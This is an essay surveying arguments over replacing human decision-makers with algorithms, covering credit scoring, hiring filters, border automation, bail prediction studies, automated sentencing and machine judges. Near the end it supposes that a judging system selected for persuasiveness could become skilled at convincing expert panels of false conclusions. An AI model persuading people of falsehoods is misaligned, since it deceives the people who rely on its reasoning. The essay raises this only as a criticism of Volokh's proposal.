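# Arguments against replacing human decision-makers with algorithms

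## How algorithms came to decide about loans, jobs, borders and punishment

Algorithmic decision-making is the use of a fixed procedure, usually a computer program, to make or help make a decision about a person, such as whether she gets a loan, a job interview, permission to enter a country or earlier release from prison. The algorithm takes in facts about a case and returns a score or a decision. People may have written the procedure themselves, or a computer may have derived it from records of past cases. Lenders, employers, border agencies and courts all use such algorithms, though some rely on them much more than others. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether algorithms should ever replace human judgement.

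*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness and machine learning, points out that lenders and employers rarely let a single employee decide as he or she sees fit. They work through bureaucracies, with formal rules and fixed roles, which grew up partly to restrain the arbitrariness and inconsistency of individual officials. Software that applies a rule the same way every time serves the same purpose. But a decent bureaucracy also makes officials give reasons and lets people challenge mistakes, because officials are inscrutable and prone to error. That practice weakens a common defence of algorithms, that human minds are black boxes too and so nobody should ask more of a machine. An organisation that hands the work to a machine still owes people those protections.

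### Three kinds of algorithm

The oldest kind of decision algorithm applies a rule that people wrote. An employer decides that a job requires a certain qualification, and a programmer writes software that rejects every applicant without it. A points table is a longer rule of the same sort, which assigns points to each fact and adds them up. Some American courts use one with nine factors, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), when they consider whether to release a defendant before trial. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk tools in criminal courts, the PSA's makers seem to have taken the weights from a statistical analysis of past defendants and rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easy. So a points table can be closer to a statistical model than it looks.

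A statistical model is built from records instead of handwritten rules. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers tried to write down what specialists know, in programs called expert systems. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) recounts in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* that the rules often fitted a messy world badly, and that getting the knowledge out of the experts took a lot of time and money. Experts also could not always explain their own reasoning. Machine learning gets round this because the programmer supplies many examples and the computer searches for the pattern that links the facts of each case to its result.

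What a model learns depends on what its examples record. An essay-marking program learns from the marks that teachers gave, so it copies their judgement, including any flaws in it. A lender's model learns from which borrowers repaid, so it predicts an event rather than somebody's opinion. This is more objective in one way, but someone first has to choose a measurable target to stand in for the real goal. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of a company that wants software to find "good" employees. The company has to decide whether "good" means selling the most or never being late, because the data can't settle that question. These models also don't need to be sophisticated. Most risk tools in criminal justice still use traditional actuarial statistics, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one real-world system built on advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania parole board.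 That system pools the results of many small decision trees.

A large language model is an AI system trained on text that can read a case file and write a reasoned decision in ordinary prose. AAA-ICDR (2025), a large American arbitration body, offers an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone. AAA-ICDR tells lawyers that the system parses the claims, analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, revises it where necessary and issues it. Both parties must opt in. Troutman's *The AI Arbitrator*, a law firm's guide to the product, explains that developers trained the system on AAA-ICDR's past awards in such cases. The guide says it is not a robot judge, because a person signs the award and remains responsible for it.

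### One loan application, from data to letter

Suppose Maria applies online to borrow £10,000. (The figures are invented, and real lenders' calculations are more elaborate.) The lender's software collects her income, rent and employment from the form, and her past debts and missed payments from a credit agency. A model fitted to thousands of earlier borrowers turns these data into a risk score, here a 12% chance of default, which means that about twelve of every hundred past borrowers with records like hers failed to repay.

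To turn Maria's 12% chance of default into a decision, the lender needs a threshold. Suppose it earns £1,500 on a loan that a customer repays and loses £6,000 on average when a customer defaults. If *p* is the chance of default, the expected profit is (1 − *p*) × 1,500 − *p* × 6,000, which is positive as long as *p* is below 1,500 / 7,500, or 20%. Maria is below that threshold and her loan has an expected profit of £600, so the software sends her a letter of approval. If the managers become more cautious and lower the threshold to 10%, the software refuses her, though nothing about her has changed and the model is exactly as accurate as before. It also refuses everyone else between 10% and 20%, at least eight in ten of whom would have repaid.

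A statistician can check a prediction against what happens later, but a decision also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and for whom. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point about courts, where somebody has to decide whether "high risk" means a 20%, 35% or 45% chance of reoffending. A low threshold detains more people who would not have reoffended, and a high one releases more people who will reoffend. They call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical, which seems correct.

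They also compare the judge and the machine as predictors. The machine predicts from *X*, the characteristics on record, such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge uses *X* too, along with *U*, information that no database holds, such as an expression of remorse. The judge's predictions are also affected by ε, which is noise from tiredness, a defendant's demeanour, and vivid cues that carry little information. The machine predicts better if ε hurts the judge's predictions more than *U* helps them. The judge's decision may also depend on matters other than prediction, such as what punishment the crime deserves.

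When a language model drafts a whole ruling, the estimate of the facts is harder to separate from the weighing of one side's interests against the other's, because both are in the same text. There may be no threshold that anyone set or could point to.

### Replacement and decision support

If the software's output settled Maria's case without a person deciding, the algorithm replaced the decision-maker. If a loan officer saw the 12%, perhaps with a recommendation, and then made up his own mind, the algorithm provided decision support. Any of the three kinds of algorithm can be used in either way. A crude written rule can replace people entirely, while the far more capable arbitration system only writes drafts.

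In practice, the boundary between human and automated decisions is blurry. Zuiderveen Borgesius warns that people who officially decide may rubber-stamp the computer's answer because they lack time or skill, or because following it lets them avoid some responsibility. An organisation can also automate one answer and leave the other to people, and software can shape a case before the human decision-maker opens the file. All three already happen at borders.

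### How far automation has gone by late 2026

Automation has gone furthest in consumer credit. In *The State of Digital Lending Readiness*, a 2024 trade survey by PYMNTS, 70% of financial institutions reported that their consumer lending was mostly automated, compared with only about a third for small-business loans. Mostly automated lending can still involve people. A specialist interviewed by International Finance cited British data in which about 55% of AI applications involved automated decision-making, but only about 2% were fully autonomous. The British figures are compatible with the survey's because they count AI applications rather than loans, so a scoring system that handles a million customers counts once.

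Surveys conflict on how often AI rejects job applicants without human review. In a survey by the résumé site MyPerfectResume, reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *73% of Employers Say They Use AI in Hiring Decisions*, 65% of hiring managers said that AI automatically rejects applicants before any human review. In a Resume Genius survey, reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, nearly 80% of hiring managers used AI, but only 6% said it could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. Both firms sell help with job applications, so neither is a disinterested source. Part of the gap probably comes from differences in what people count as AI. A further 19% in the Resume Genius survey said that AI screens out some candidates under rules that humans set, and a manager with such a filter could truthfully tell MyPerfectResume that AI automatically rejects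 applicants. *AI Hiring*, published by SHRM, an American association of personnel managers, supports this explanation. In it, a software executive says that recruiters commonly automate rejections on basic criteria such as location or experience, but that AI rarely makes nuanced hiring decisions independently.

A border agency can automate approvals while leaving refusals to people. Visitors who do not need a visa for the United Kingdom must usually obtain an electronic travel authorisation, and 23.2 million were granted in the year to June 2026, according to the Home Office's *How many people come to the UK each year?* (2026). Software issues the authorisations, but a trained officer always makes complex or adverse decisions, according to the Home Office's *Electronic travel authorisation* privacy notice. Applicants who object to automated processing can apply for an ordinary visit visa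 instead. VisasNews counts 30,050 refusals, or roughly one for every 775 applications.

Canada has a similar arrangement for visitors who want to extend their stay. The immigration department's page *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications* describes a tool that approves eligibility in routine cases and never refuses or recommends refusal. Officers run the security checks and make the final decision. Critics are not satisfied with this. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports on a study of the department's wider use of automated visa sorting, which found that sorting affects outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal.

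The British government leaves asylum decisions to its caseworkers but gives them two tools built on a large language model, one to summarise the claimant's interview and one to search and summarise policy on the country of origin. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Norris (2026) said that caseworkers cannot use the summarising tool to decide a claim. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, by Open Rights Group, a campaign group that wants both tools suspended, argues that a summary can leave out or reframe a fact crucial to the claim. It notes that 9% of the summaries in the Home Office's own pilot were inaccurate or incomplete. The minister may be right that caseworkers make the decisions, but a caseworker who relies on a bad summary is judging a slightly different account from the one the claimant gave.

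Sentencing tools mostly advise judges, and machines that hand down sentences themselves are, for now, mostly a proposal. Scores such as the PSA and the commercial product COMPAS inform decisions about bail, sentence and parole, but in the research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, a human always makes the final decision. The effect of the advice has been modest at most. In the first randomised field trial, which covered pretrial decisions, judges who saw the PSA's recommendation followed it 70% of the time, and their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who never saw it.

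### "Cannot" and "should not"

Critics of replacing human decision-makers with algorithms tend to conflate two claims. The first is that algorithms cannot do the job because they miss relevant facts or reason badly about them. Better technology could refute this claim. The second is that algorithms should not do the job even if they could do it well, which no improvement in performance would refute. A simple way to tell the claims apart is to ask whether the objection would still apply to a machine that made no mistakes.

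*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) contains both the claim that AI cannot decide legal cases and the claim that it must not. Researchers gave language models the qualifying examination for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. The examiners, who included judges, found "cardinal errors" of legal logic and said that one model's work would have been disqualified outright. This is evidence for the first claim, at least for the models of 2025. One judge made the second claim, saying that AI may help with the mechanical work but "what it must never do is decide for us". That claim needs a separate argument, because it would rule out even a model that earned a perfect mark.

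Evidence that machines cannot do something also dates quickly and depends on the task. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) compared judgments that chatbots and people had drafted in a hypothetical consumer dispute, and the chatbots did better on key measures. Even Llama 2, the weakest of them, beat the humans on comprehensiveness and accuracy. One invented case does not represent a court's workload, but these models were old by the standards of late 2026, and drafting a judgment is close to the centre of what people said machines could not do. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) takes up a harder question that experiments will have to answer, whether AI models track human judgements of what is "reasonable", a standard that the law leaves deliberately vague.

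Eight objections to replacement recur in the debate:

1. Rules never foresee every case, so someone has to work out what they mean when an unexpected one arrives (interpretation).
2. An experienced person takes in the whole applicant and notices things that no form records (intuition).
3. An algorithm's errors can fall more heavily on some groups than on others (bias).
4. People who know what the machine rewards will bend their behaviour to suit it (conformity).
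5. Many deciders with different outlooks are better than one algorithm that everybody uses (pluralism).
6. Nobody can punish a machine, or make it answer for a bad decision (sanctions).
7. Someone whose future is at stake deserves a decider who can feel what that is like (empathy).
8. Government by algorithm moves power from citizens to the experts who design the systems (technocracy).

The objections from sanctions and technocracy would still apply to a machine that never made mistakes. The objection from intuition is largely a prediction about how well machines will perform, and it could prove wrong. The objections from interpretation and empathy can each be made as a claim about what machines can do or as a claim about what people owe one another, and a good reply to the first claim may not answer the second.

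## The case for letting the algorithm decide

People who favour replacement usually start from the principle that a court or a lender owes each person the best decision it can get, whether a human or a program makes it. In *Robophobia*, a law review article, Woods argues that an algorithm should be judged by whether it does the job better than the current method, which a list of its flaws can't show. By this test, if loan officers wrongly refuse two good borrowers in ten and software wrongly refuses one, without lending to any more bad borrowers, the software should decide. The rest of the case is mostly evidence that algorithms often pass this test, and some of that evidence predates almost all the software in question.

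### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of using facts about a patient to make a prediction. In the clinical method, a psychologist or psychiatrist considers the case, perhaps discusses it with colleagues, and makes a judgement. In the statistical method, which later authors often call mechanical, somebody puts the facts into a fixed formula or table and reads off the answer. Meehl was a practising psychotherapist, so he had no professional reason to favour the formula.

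Meehl found twenty studies that allowed a comparison. According to Cremieux's essay *The Holistic Judgment Conceit*, the formula won eleven and tied eight, and the clinicians' only win turned out to rest on a statistical mistake. Eleven years later he counted again and found 33 wins for the formula, 17 ties and one win for the clinicians, which also turned out to be an error.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, combined the results of earlier studies on human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and in most of the others the two methods did about equally well. Clinicians did better in no more than 5% of 136 studies, according to a later preface to Meehl's book, quoted in Pollock's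 *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*.

Formulas have a reliable but modest advantage, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2024), which the blog Conversable Economist summarises. In the median study, formulas were right 73% of the time and clinicians 68%. Nobody in a small clinic would notice the difference, but over a million cases it amounts to 50,000 more correct judgments. Formulas also cost very little to run, which is a reason to use them even when they are only as accurate as clinicians.

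Meehl thought the explanation was simply that people are bad at weighing many facts at once and don't apply their own weights consistently. A supermarket clerk adds up the prices instead of looking at the groceries and guessing the total. In an example Cremieux gives from education, a combination of school rank and aptitude scores predicted students' results well, but the prediction got worse when researchers added counsellors' intuitive judgements.

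Meehl's claim was only about combining facts. He granted that whoever builds the formula should ask clinicians which facts to include, so on his view experts still have an important job to do before the formula is applied to a patient.

### Noise

Sunstein argues that algorithms can avoid both bias and noise. Bias, in the statistical sense, is an average error in one direction. A noisy judge might decide the same case differently before and after lunch, or in good and bad weather. Noise also arises when two judges are each consistent but disagree with each other, because the result then depends on which judge a defendant gets.

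The two kinds of error add up in a simple way. Let *t* be the right answer in a case and *X* the answer of a judge picked at random. Let *m* be the average of all the judges' answers. Then *X* − *t*, the judge's error, equals (*X* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*). If we square this and average over all the judges, the cross term disappears, because *X* − *m* averages zero. That leaves:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

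Here bias is *m* − *t*, and noise is the standard deviation of the judges' answers, which measures how widely they spread around their average. Squaring the errors keeps those in opposite directions from cancelling out, and it makes one large error count for more than several small ones.

Suppose the just sentence for some offence is 12 months. Judges give 14 months on average, with a standard deviation of 5, so their bias is 2, their noise is 5, and their mean squared error is 2² + 5² = 29. An algorithm that gives 15 months every time has a bias of 3 and no noise, so its error is 3² = 9. The algorithm is more biased than the judges but has less than a third of their error. Its error would not exceed theirs until its sentence rose above about 17 months.

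The gain is easier to see from the defendant's point of view. If the judges' sentences follow a bell curve, about one in six offenders gets more than 19 months and another one in six gets less than 9 for the same crime, whereas the algorithm gives everyone 15 months.

In this example, however, the algorithm gives every offender three months too many, and a hundred offenders serve a hundred more months in total than they would under the judges. Squared error doesn't measure this total, so calling the algorithm better already assumes a view of what "better" means. Bias is also harder to measure than noise. A court service can measure noise by giving several judges the same file, but to measure bias it would have to know the right sentence. A reform could therefore reduce visible noise while adding bias that nobody can detect.

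### The New York bail study

Bail avoids much of this difficulty because researchers can check a bail prediction against what the defendant later did. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, the judge should consider only the risk that the defendant will not come back to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) compared judges' decisions with an algorithm's predictions. The paper's headline claims about reducing crime in the New York data refer to missed court dates, which it calls "crime" as shorthand.

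The data covered 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers set aside about 203,000 cases for a final check, trained the algorithm on four-fifths of the rest and tested it on the remaining fifth. The algorithm was a long series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. It used the current charge, the criminal record and the defendant's age, but not race.

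Judges treated some very risky defendants as if they were safe. They released 73.6% of all defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The algorithm predicted that 62.6% of the riskiest 1% would miss court. Judges released nearly half of this group, and 56.3% of those released did miss court.

Showing that the algorithm would do better overall is harder, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues give a made-up example. Suppose judges can see gang tattoos, which the data don't record, and they jail every young man who has one. The young men they release have no tattoos and mostly turn up in court. An algorithm trained on those records would rate young men as low-risk and release the ones with tattoos too. This is called the selective labels problem, because the decisions being tested also determine which outcomes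 ("labels") the researchers see.

The researchers first used only defendants whom judges had released, so they knew how each one had behaved and didn't have to guess. Which judge heard a case depended on who was working that day, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of their defendants. The researchers took these released defendants and had the algorithm choose which of them it would have jailed, riskiest first, until its overall jailing rate matched that of a stricter group of judges.

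Compared with the most lenient fifth of judges, the next most lenient fifth jailed an extra 6.6% of all defendants, and missed court dates fell by 9.9%. With the same number of extra jailings, the algorithm would have cut missed court dates by 20.1%. It could also have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by jailing only an extra 2.8% of defendants. The algorithm would have taken all its extra detainees from the 12% of defendants with the highest predicted risk, while the stricter judges took only a third of theirs from that group.

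A full replacement would also release some people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to guess how those people would have behaved. They assumed that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. On that assumption, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimate in the published version (2018) that the algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. In the working paper, they also tested a very pessimistic assumption, that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. The gains shrank to roughly 14% and 19%.

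The judges may have been pursuing other goals, such as preventing violence, so Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether the algorithm would also do better on those. Its choices would have reduced re-arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3%, although they had trained it only on missed court dates. Another version, which could not jail more black or Hispanic defendants than the judges had, achieved almost the same gain. In data on 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties, they estimated that an algorithm could similarly reduce crime (there including re-arrests) by 18.8% or the number of people in jail by 24.5%.

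The study also has direct evidence about noise. The researchers trained a second algorithm to imitate the judges, using only the judges' past decisions and no information about how defendants behaved. Then they let the imitation choose whom to jail. With the same 6.6% of extra jailings, it cut missed court dates by 13.4%, compared with 9.9% for the real judges. It had less information than the judges, since it never saw the defendants, but it did better because it applied their usual rule every time. Imitations of individual judges also beat the real judges, so the improvement doesn't come just from pooling many people's opinions. On average, whatever the judges picked up in the courtroom made their predictions worse.

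These figures come from a simulation in which judges always do what the algorithm recommends. The researchers say they are measuring the possible gain, not proposing to let algorithms decide. In the field trial of the PSA, where judges were free to ignore the advice, error rates barely changed. Ashesh Rambachan's later, more cautious estimate for New York is that at least 20% of the city's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Sunstein also cites research in which the best 10% of bail judges outperform the algorithm, though defendants can't choose to appear before one of them.

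Bail is also a favourable case for algorithms, because there is one narrow question to answer and many records to learn from. Sunstein contrasts it with the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used detailed data on children from birth to age nine to predict how their families would be doing when the children were fifteen. None predicted well. On single events, such as whether a parent had lost a job, the best methods did only slightly better than chance. An algorithm with that accuracy might still beat a social worker's guess, but its predictions would be a poor reason for intervening in a family's life.

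### Is there a right to a human decision?

Some people think they are entitled to a human decision even if a machine would decide better. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions that include explicit consent. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, a 2020 law review article, Huq looks for a justification for such a right against the state. Because people design and train every algorithm, every machine decision already involves humans in one sense, so Huq concludes that the right has to mean a person who steps in after the machine has classified somebody. He considers four grounds for this right and rejects each as a general justification.

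Huq quickly rejects the argument that people should decide because they are more accurate. On tasks that both can do, he says, machines tend to make fewer mistakes overall. He takes seriously the concern that machines' mistakes may fall more heavily on one race, but he doesn't think that returning the work to people who make more mistakes solves that problem.

The person being judged may want to take part in the decision for its own sake, or she may know something that would change it. Huq doubts that taking part requires a human decision-maker. A welfare claimant may find it more humiliating to explain her failings to a powerful stranger than to fill in a form for a computer. She may also hope for mercy, but nobody has a right to it.

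The wish to correct mistakes is a stronger argument for human review. Huq discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when a conscientious official looked into it. Huq replies that we should consider all the cases, not just hers. Human reviewers will fix some errors and introduce others, and he cites studies in which overrides made risk tools less accurate. The people who appeal may be those with the most money or education, and some of them will have no good case. When a reviewer reverses a correct refusal, a benefit goes to the wrong person or a dangerous defendant goes free.

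His main example is federal sentencing. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the sentencing guidelines, in effect a simple algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Differences between judges then grew sharply, and nearly doubled in some places. Some studies found that racial disparities grew as well.

A government should have reasons for what it does to people and treat them as individuals. Huq points out that officials often act without giving reasons, as the Supreme Court does when it declines to hear a case. He adds that an algorithm embodies reasons, which its designers supplied when they chose its goal and data.

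Huq borrows an example from philosophy to discuss treating people as individuals. A laptop screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone who walks past and sees blue has evidence that depends on what the screen was showing. Someone who knows only the nine-in-ten figure would believe the screen was blue whatever it showed. If courts punished people on the second kind of evidence, the punishment wouldn't deter anyone, because it wouldn't depend on what they had done. Huq accepts that this counts against statistical evidence when a court assigns blame for the past, but he says that most government algorithms make predictions, where the objection has much less force.

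Huq shares the worry that automation makes it cheaper for the state to use its power and favours organisations that hold a lot of data. But he doesn't think scattered individual requests for human review would do much about either problem, and he sees breaking up concentrations of power as a more direct remedy.

Huq suggests a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human one. At a minimum, the algorithm must not rely on flawed data and must meet the ordinary standards of its industry. It must also satisfy the requirements of due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details for later work. Audits of the whole system would serve most of the purposes of individual review. Taylor's complaint would then be that the state judged her with a bad system, and the remedy would be a better system.

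Huq's argument about the overall error rate is persuasive against a universal right to a human decision, but less satisfying as an answer to Taylor. An audit that reduces errors next year doesn't give her a home now. She could have a right to get a false record corrected without having a right to a human decision on her whole application, and Huq's argument does little to undermine that narrower right.

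Unlike many enthusiasts for automation, he also thinks machines should not decide where there is nothing measurable to predict or where the decision has a moral component. In his view, this rules out much of what happens at a trial. In 2020 he saw no prospect of machines handling moral questions in the foreseeable future. Although writing a moral argument is easier than getting one right, that forecast looks shakier now that language models draft reasoned awards.

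### Automating the sentence itself

Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, goes further than Huq and argues that in principle a machine may set criminal sentences. His argument runs as follows:

1. A properly designed system will come closer to the just sentence than human judges do.
2. There is a moral reason to use the method that comes closest to the just sentence.
3. So there is a moral reason to use such a system.
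4. Courts ought to use the method that the balance of reasons supports.
5. If there is a reason for a method and all else is equal, the balance of reasons supports it.

It follows that courts ought to use the system, all else being equal. Opponents can accept all five steps but argue that all else is not equal, and Thomsen spends much of his chapter on this question. For example, he replies to the privacy objection that the system needs no more information about an offender than a judge does.

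He thinks programmers should write out a theory of just punishment, specifying which facts matter and how much. He doesn't want a system that learns from past sentences, because it would copy their flaws, and he thinks courts have been punishing people too harshly, often far too harshly. Judges would still establish some of the facts, such as whether there were mitigating circumstances, and prosecutors would still choose the charges. The machine would weigh the facts, which Meehl thought people do badly.

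The argument depends almost entirely on its first premise. The bail study can't support it, because no later event shows whether a sentence was just. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves warn against moving from bail to sentencing, where retribution, deterrence and remorse matter as well as the risk of reoffending. Philosophers also disagree about which theory of punishment is right. Thomsen would handle this by giving weight to several theories, but if the weights are wrong, the algorithm will repeat the error in every case, like the one that always gives 15 months when the right sentence is 12, and nobody will know what the right sentence was.

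Thomsen has a different worry about putting his proposal into practice. Somebody has to decide what goes into the system, and he thinks penal populism, the political pressure for ever harsher punishment, could lead to its misuse in the countries most likely to build one. He concludes that automated sentencing is desirable in theory but that it may well be wrong to attempt it.

### Resistance as a bias

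Algorithms often do at least as well as people, yet people resist them. Woods thinks that much of this resistance is a bias, which he calls robophobia. In several studies patients preferred a human doctor to a machine even when they knew that the doctor was less effective, and some were willing to pay considerably more for one. People also rate doctors who use computerised aids as less competent. Meehl campaigned for statistical prediction from the 1950s, but doctors still mostly prefer their own intuition. Huq gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had a highly effective algorithm for finding dangerous water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgement in 2018 and found far fewer of them.

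One of Woods's examples is weaker. He complains that Arizona's governor shut down Uber's self-driving programme after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, but did nothing comparable about human drivers, whose crashes killed 1,010 people that year. Human drivers covered vastly more miles, so judging which was safer means comparing death rates rather than totals, as Woods's own test requires.

Sunstein agrees that people forgive humans more readily than algorithms, but he doesn't think this is always irrational. Someone may enjoy making her own decisions, or want the responsibility. This is a reasonable defence of a person who picks her own investments, but not of a judge or a loan officer, because a worse decision would harm somebody else.

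Woods does not claim that every preference for humans is a mistake. He grants that badly designed algorithms can deepen discrimination, that people sometimes trust machines too much, and that a patient who values a doctor's warmth may be better off with a human. But if warmth is part of good care, a comparison of diagnostic error rates omits part of what the doctor gives the patient, and her preference may not be a bias.

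## The argument that rules need a human interpreter

Thomsen's sentencing machine would work only if its programmers could write down in advance every fact that matters to a just sentence. Many lawyers doubt that anyone can list all the relevant facts for any important rule. However carefully a legislature words a rule, a case it didn't foresee will eventually arise, and somebody will have to decide what the rule means for that case. Critics of replacement argue that only a person can do this properly.

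### Vehicles in the park

The standard example comes from the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who in 1958 imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule clearly keeps out cars, but it is unclear whether it keeps out bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart said that a general word like "vehicle" has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of debatable cases around it. He later called this feature of rules their open texture. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller replied that a rule's purpose matters even in the core. His example was a working army truck that some townspeople want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but whether the memorial breaks the rule depends on whether the rule exists to protect children from traffic or to keep machinery out of a green space.

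Legislatures often use open-ended words deliberately. An English court must sentence an adult who possesses certain prohibited firearms to at least five years in prison, unless it finds "exceptional circumstances" relating to the offence or the offender that justify a shorter term. A widow might find her late husband's wartime pistol in a drawer and keep it as a memento, not knowing that this is a crime. The statute doesn't list her situation, and a longer list of exceptions wouldn't help much, because the clause is meant for cases that nobody anticipated. In *R v Rehman and Wood* (2005), the Court of Appeal said that circumstances are exceptional if a five-year sentence would be arbitrary and disproportionate. This test is also open-ended, and it explicitly calls for a moral judgment.

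The argument against replacement then runs as follows:

1. Rules use open terms, such as "reasonable" and "exceptional circumstances".
2. To apply an open term to an unforeseen case, the decision-maker has to judge what the rule is for.
3. That judgement is partly moral.
4. An algorithm extends patterns from past cases and makes no moral judgement.
5. So an algorithm cannot properly apply such rules to unforeseen cases.

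The third step holds only for some readers of a statute. Davis (2018), in *Law Without Mind*, argues that someone can describe the law, or predict what a court will do, without moral judgement, but that anyone who looks to the law for moral guidance needs it, because the law alone is too indeterminate to tell her what to do. A lawyer estimating the widow's chances only has to predict, but the judge who has to decide whether five years would be disproportionate can't just predict what judges will say, because the decision is hers. Davis accepts that his argument supports keeping human interpreters only until computers can make moral judgements too.

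### Patterns and individual justice

The fourth step was easy to believe when legal algorithms were simple. *Algorithms and adjudication* (Lucy, 2023) discusses a well-known program that predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy. It looked for frequent words and phrases in 584 cases and learned which ones went with a violation. But the court had already decided those cases, and the program used the court's summary of the facts, written by people who knew the result. It also did not understand the words. Such a program might detect that the widow's case resembles earlier firearms cases, but not that it differs from them in a way that ought to matter.

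Reuben Binns, a computer scientist, connects this worry to an ideal he calls individual justice, which requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. A statistical model can only generalise, so two borrowers with the same data get the same score, however different their lives are. Binns treats this as a reason to keep human judgement in the process.

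Individual justice must still rest on general reasons. If the widow deserves a shorter sentence because she didn't know she was breaking the law and posed no danger to anyone, then so does anyone else of whom both things are true. But a human judge can recognise that a fact matters even when no form has a box for it. This is a good objection to using a points table with nine factors, but a much weaker one to using a language model, which reads the whole file and can respond to facts that nobody listed.

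Philosophers have long drawn a similar contrast. Kant distinguished applying a rule one already has from judging a case for which one still has to find the general idea. Hannah Arendt, writing in 1971 about the officials who planned the Vietnam War, complained that they "did not judge; they calculated". One can accept this contrast and still deny that calculation ever replaces judgement. A complete description of a traffic light's circuits wouldn't explain what the light is for, because people supply its purpose. A sentencing algorithm likewise gets its purpose from its designers, so on this view the widow still receives a human judgement, though the designers made it before they had heard of her.

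### Why more data won't finish the law

Lucy thinks that "technological evangelists" misunderstand what appeal courts do. These enthusiasts expect that enough data will eventually make the law completely certain, leaving courts almost nothing to decide. But in a hard case, the two sides agree on the facts and disagree about the law. There may be no rule yet, as in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), where the House of Lords had to decide whether a manufacturer owed a duty of care to the final consumer of its product. Two rules may conflict. In *Riggs v Palmer* (1889), a young man who had poisoned his grandfather stood to inherit under the will. New York law required courts to give effect to valid wills, but it also held that nobody may profit from his own wrong. Everyone may agree on a rule but not on what it means, as when English judges argued for years over what counts as "intention" in murder.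 And sometimes any answer is morally troubling, as when a court had to decide whether surgeons could separate conjoined twins.

Judges in such cases ask which answer is consistent with established rules, which fits the wider principles of the legal system, and which would have acceptable consequences. They can weigh these considerations differently in good faith, which is why appeal judges sometimes dissent. A bigger database wouldn't remove the disagreement, because missing information doesn't cause it. Lucy concludes that people who promise perfectly certain law are in effect proposing to abolish adjudication rather than improve it.

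This is convincing as a reply to the evangelists, but it doesn't show that the interpreter has to be human. If competent judges can reach different answers in *Riggs*, reaching one of them doesn't disqualify a machine. Lucy also wants people to decide because nobody can follow how a large neural network arrives at its output, so its rulings would be neither transparent nor open to rational criticism. When he wrote, he could say that machines lacked publicly stated, explicable decisions. Language models now produce long explanations for their answers, so the dispute is now about whether those explanations give the real reasons and whether that matters.

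### Judging by the opinion alone

Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, argues that it doesn't matter whether the interpreter is human. He proposes the John Henry Test for machine judges, named after the railroad worker of American folklore who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average judges each write opinions in the same ten cases, and a panel of experts reads the opinions without knowing who wrote which. If the program's opinions persuade the panel at least as well as the average judge's do, Volokh would consider the program good enough for the job. It doesn't have to match the best judges, because the court couldn't have hired ten of them.

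Volokh imagines two AI judges. Judge Hal applies legal rules programmed into it. Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against binding precedents, which hardly resembles following rules. Volokh would still appoint Robby if the panel found its opinions more faithful to the law than Hal's, because "rule-following is as rule-following does." He would judge an opinion about an open term such as "reasonable" the same way, by whether it persuades the experts. He adds the familiar defence that human judges often can't say with confidence why they reached a decision either.

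Lucy objects that the test would be hard to run, because litigants would know that their judge was a machine unless someone deceived them. But the litigants can know this as long as the panel doesn't, and Lucy grants that a court could run the two systems side by side and compare the results. He also asks why anyone would imitate something that works reasonably well. An obvious reason is to reduce cost and delay. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas cites backlogs of about 30 million cases in India and about 100 million in Brazil.

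A more serious problem is that Volokh uses persuasion as the measure of correctness. His machine would write the best argument for each possible result and then choose the most persuasive. A good advocate can often persuade a panel of something false, and a machine selected for persuasiveness might become very good at this. Volokh replies that we have no better way of choosing human judges. That is fair, but we don't usually choose human judges by having them write opinions for both sides and keeping the more persuasive one.

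### Right answers for the wrong reasons

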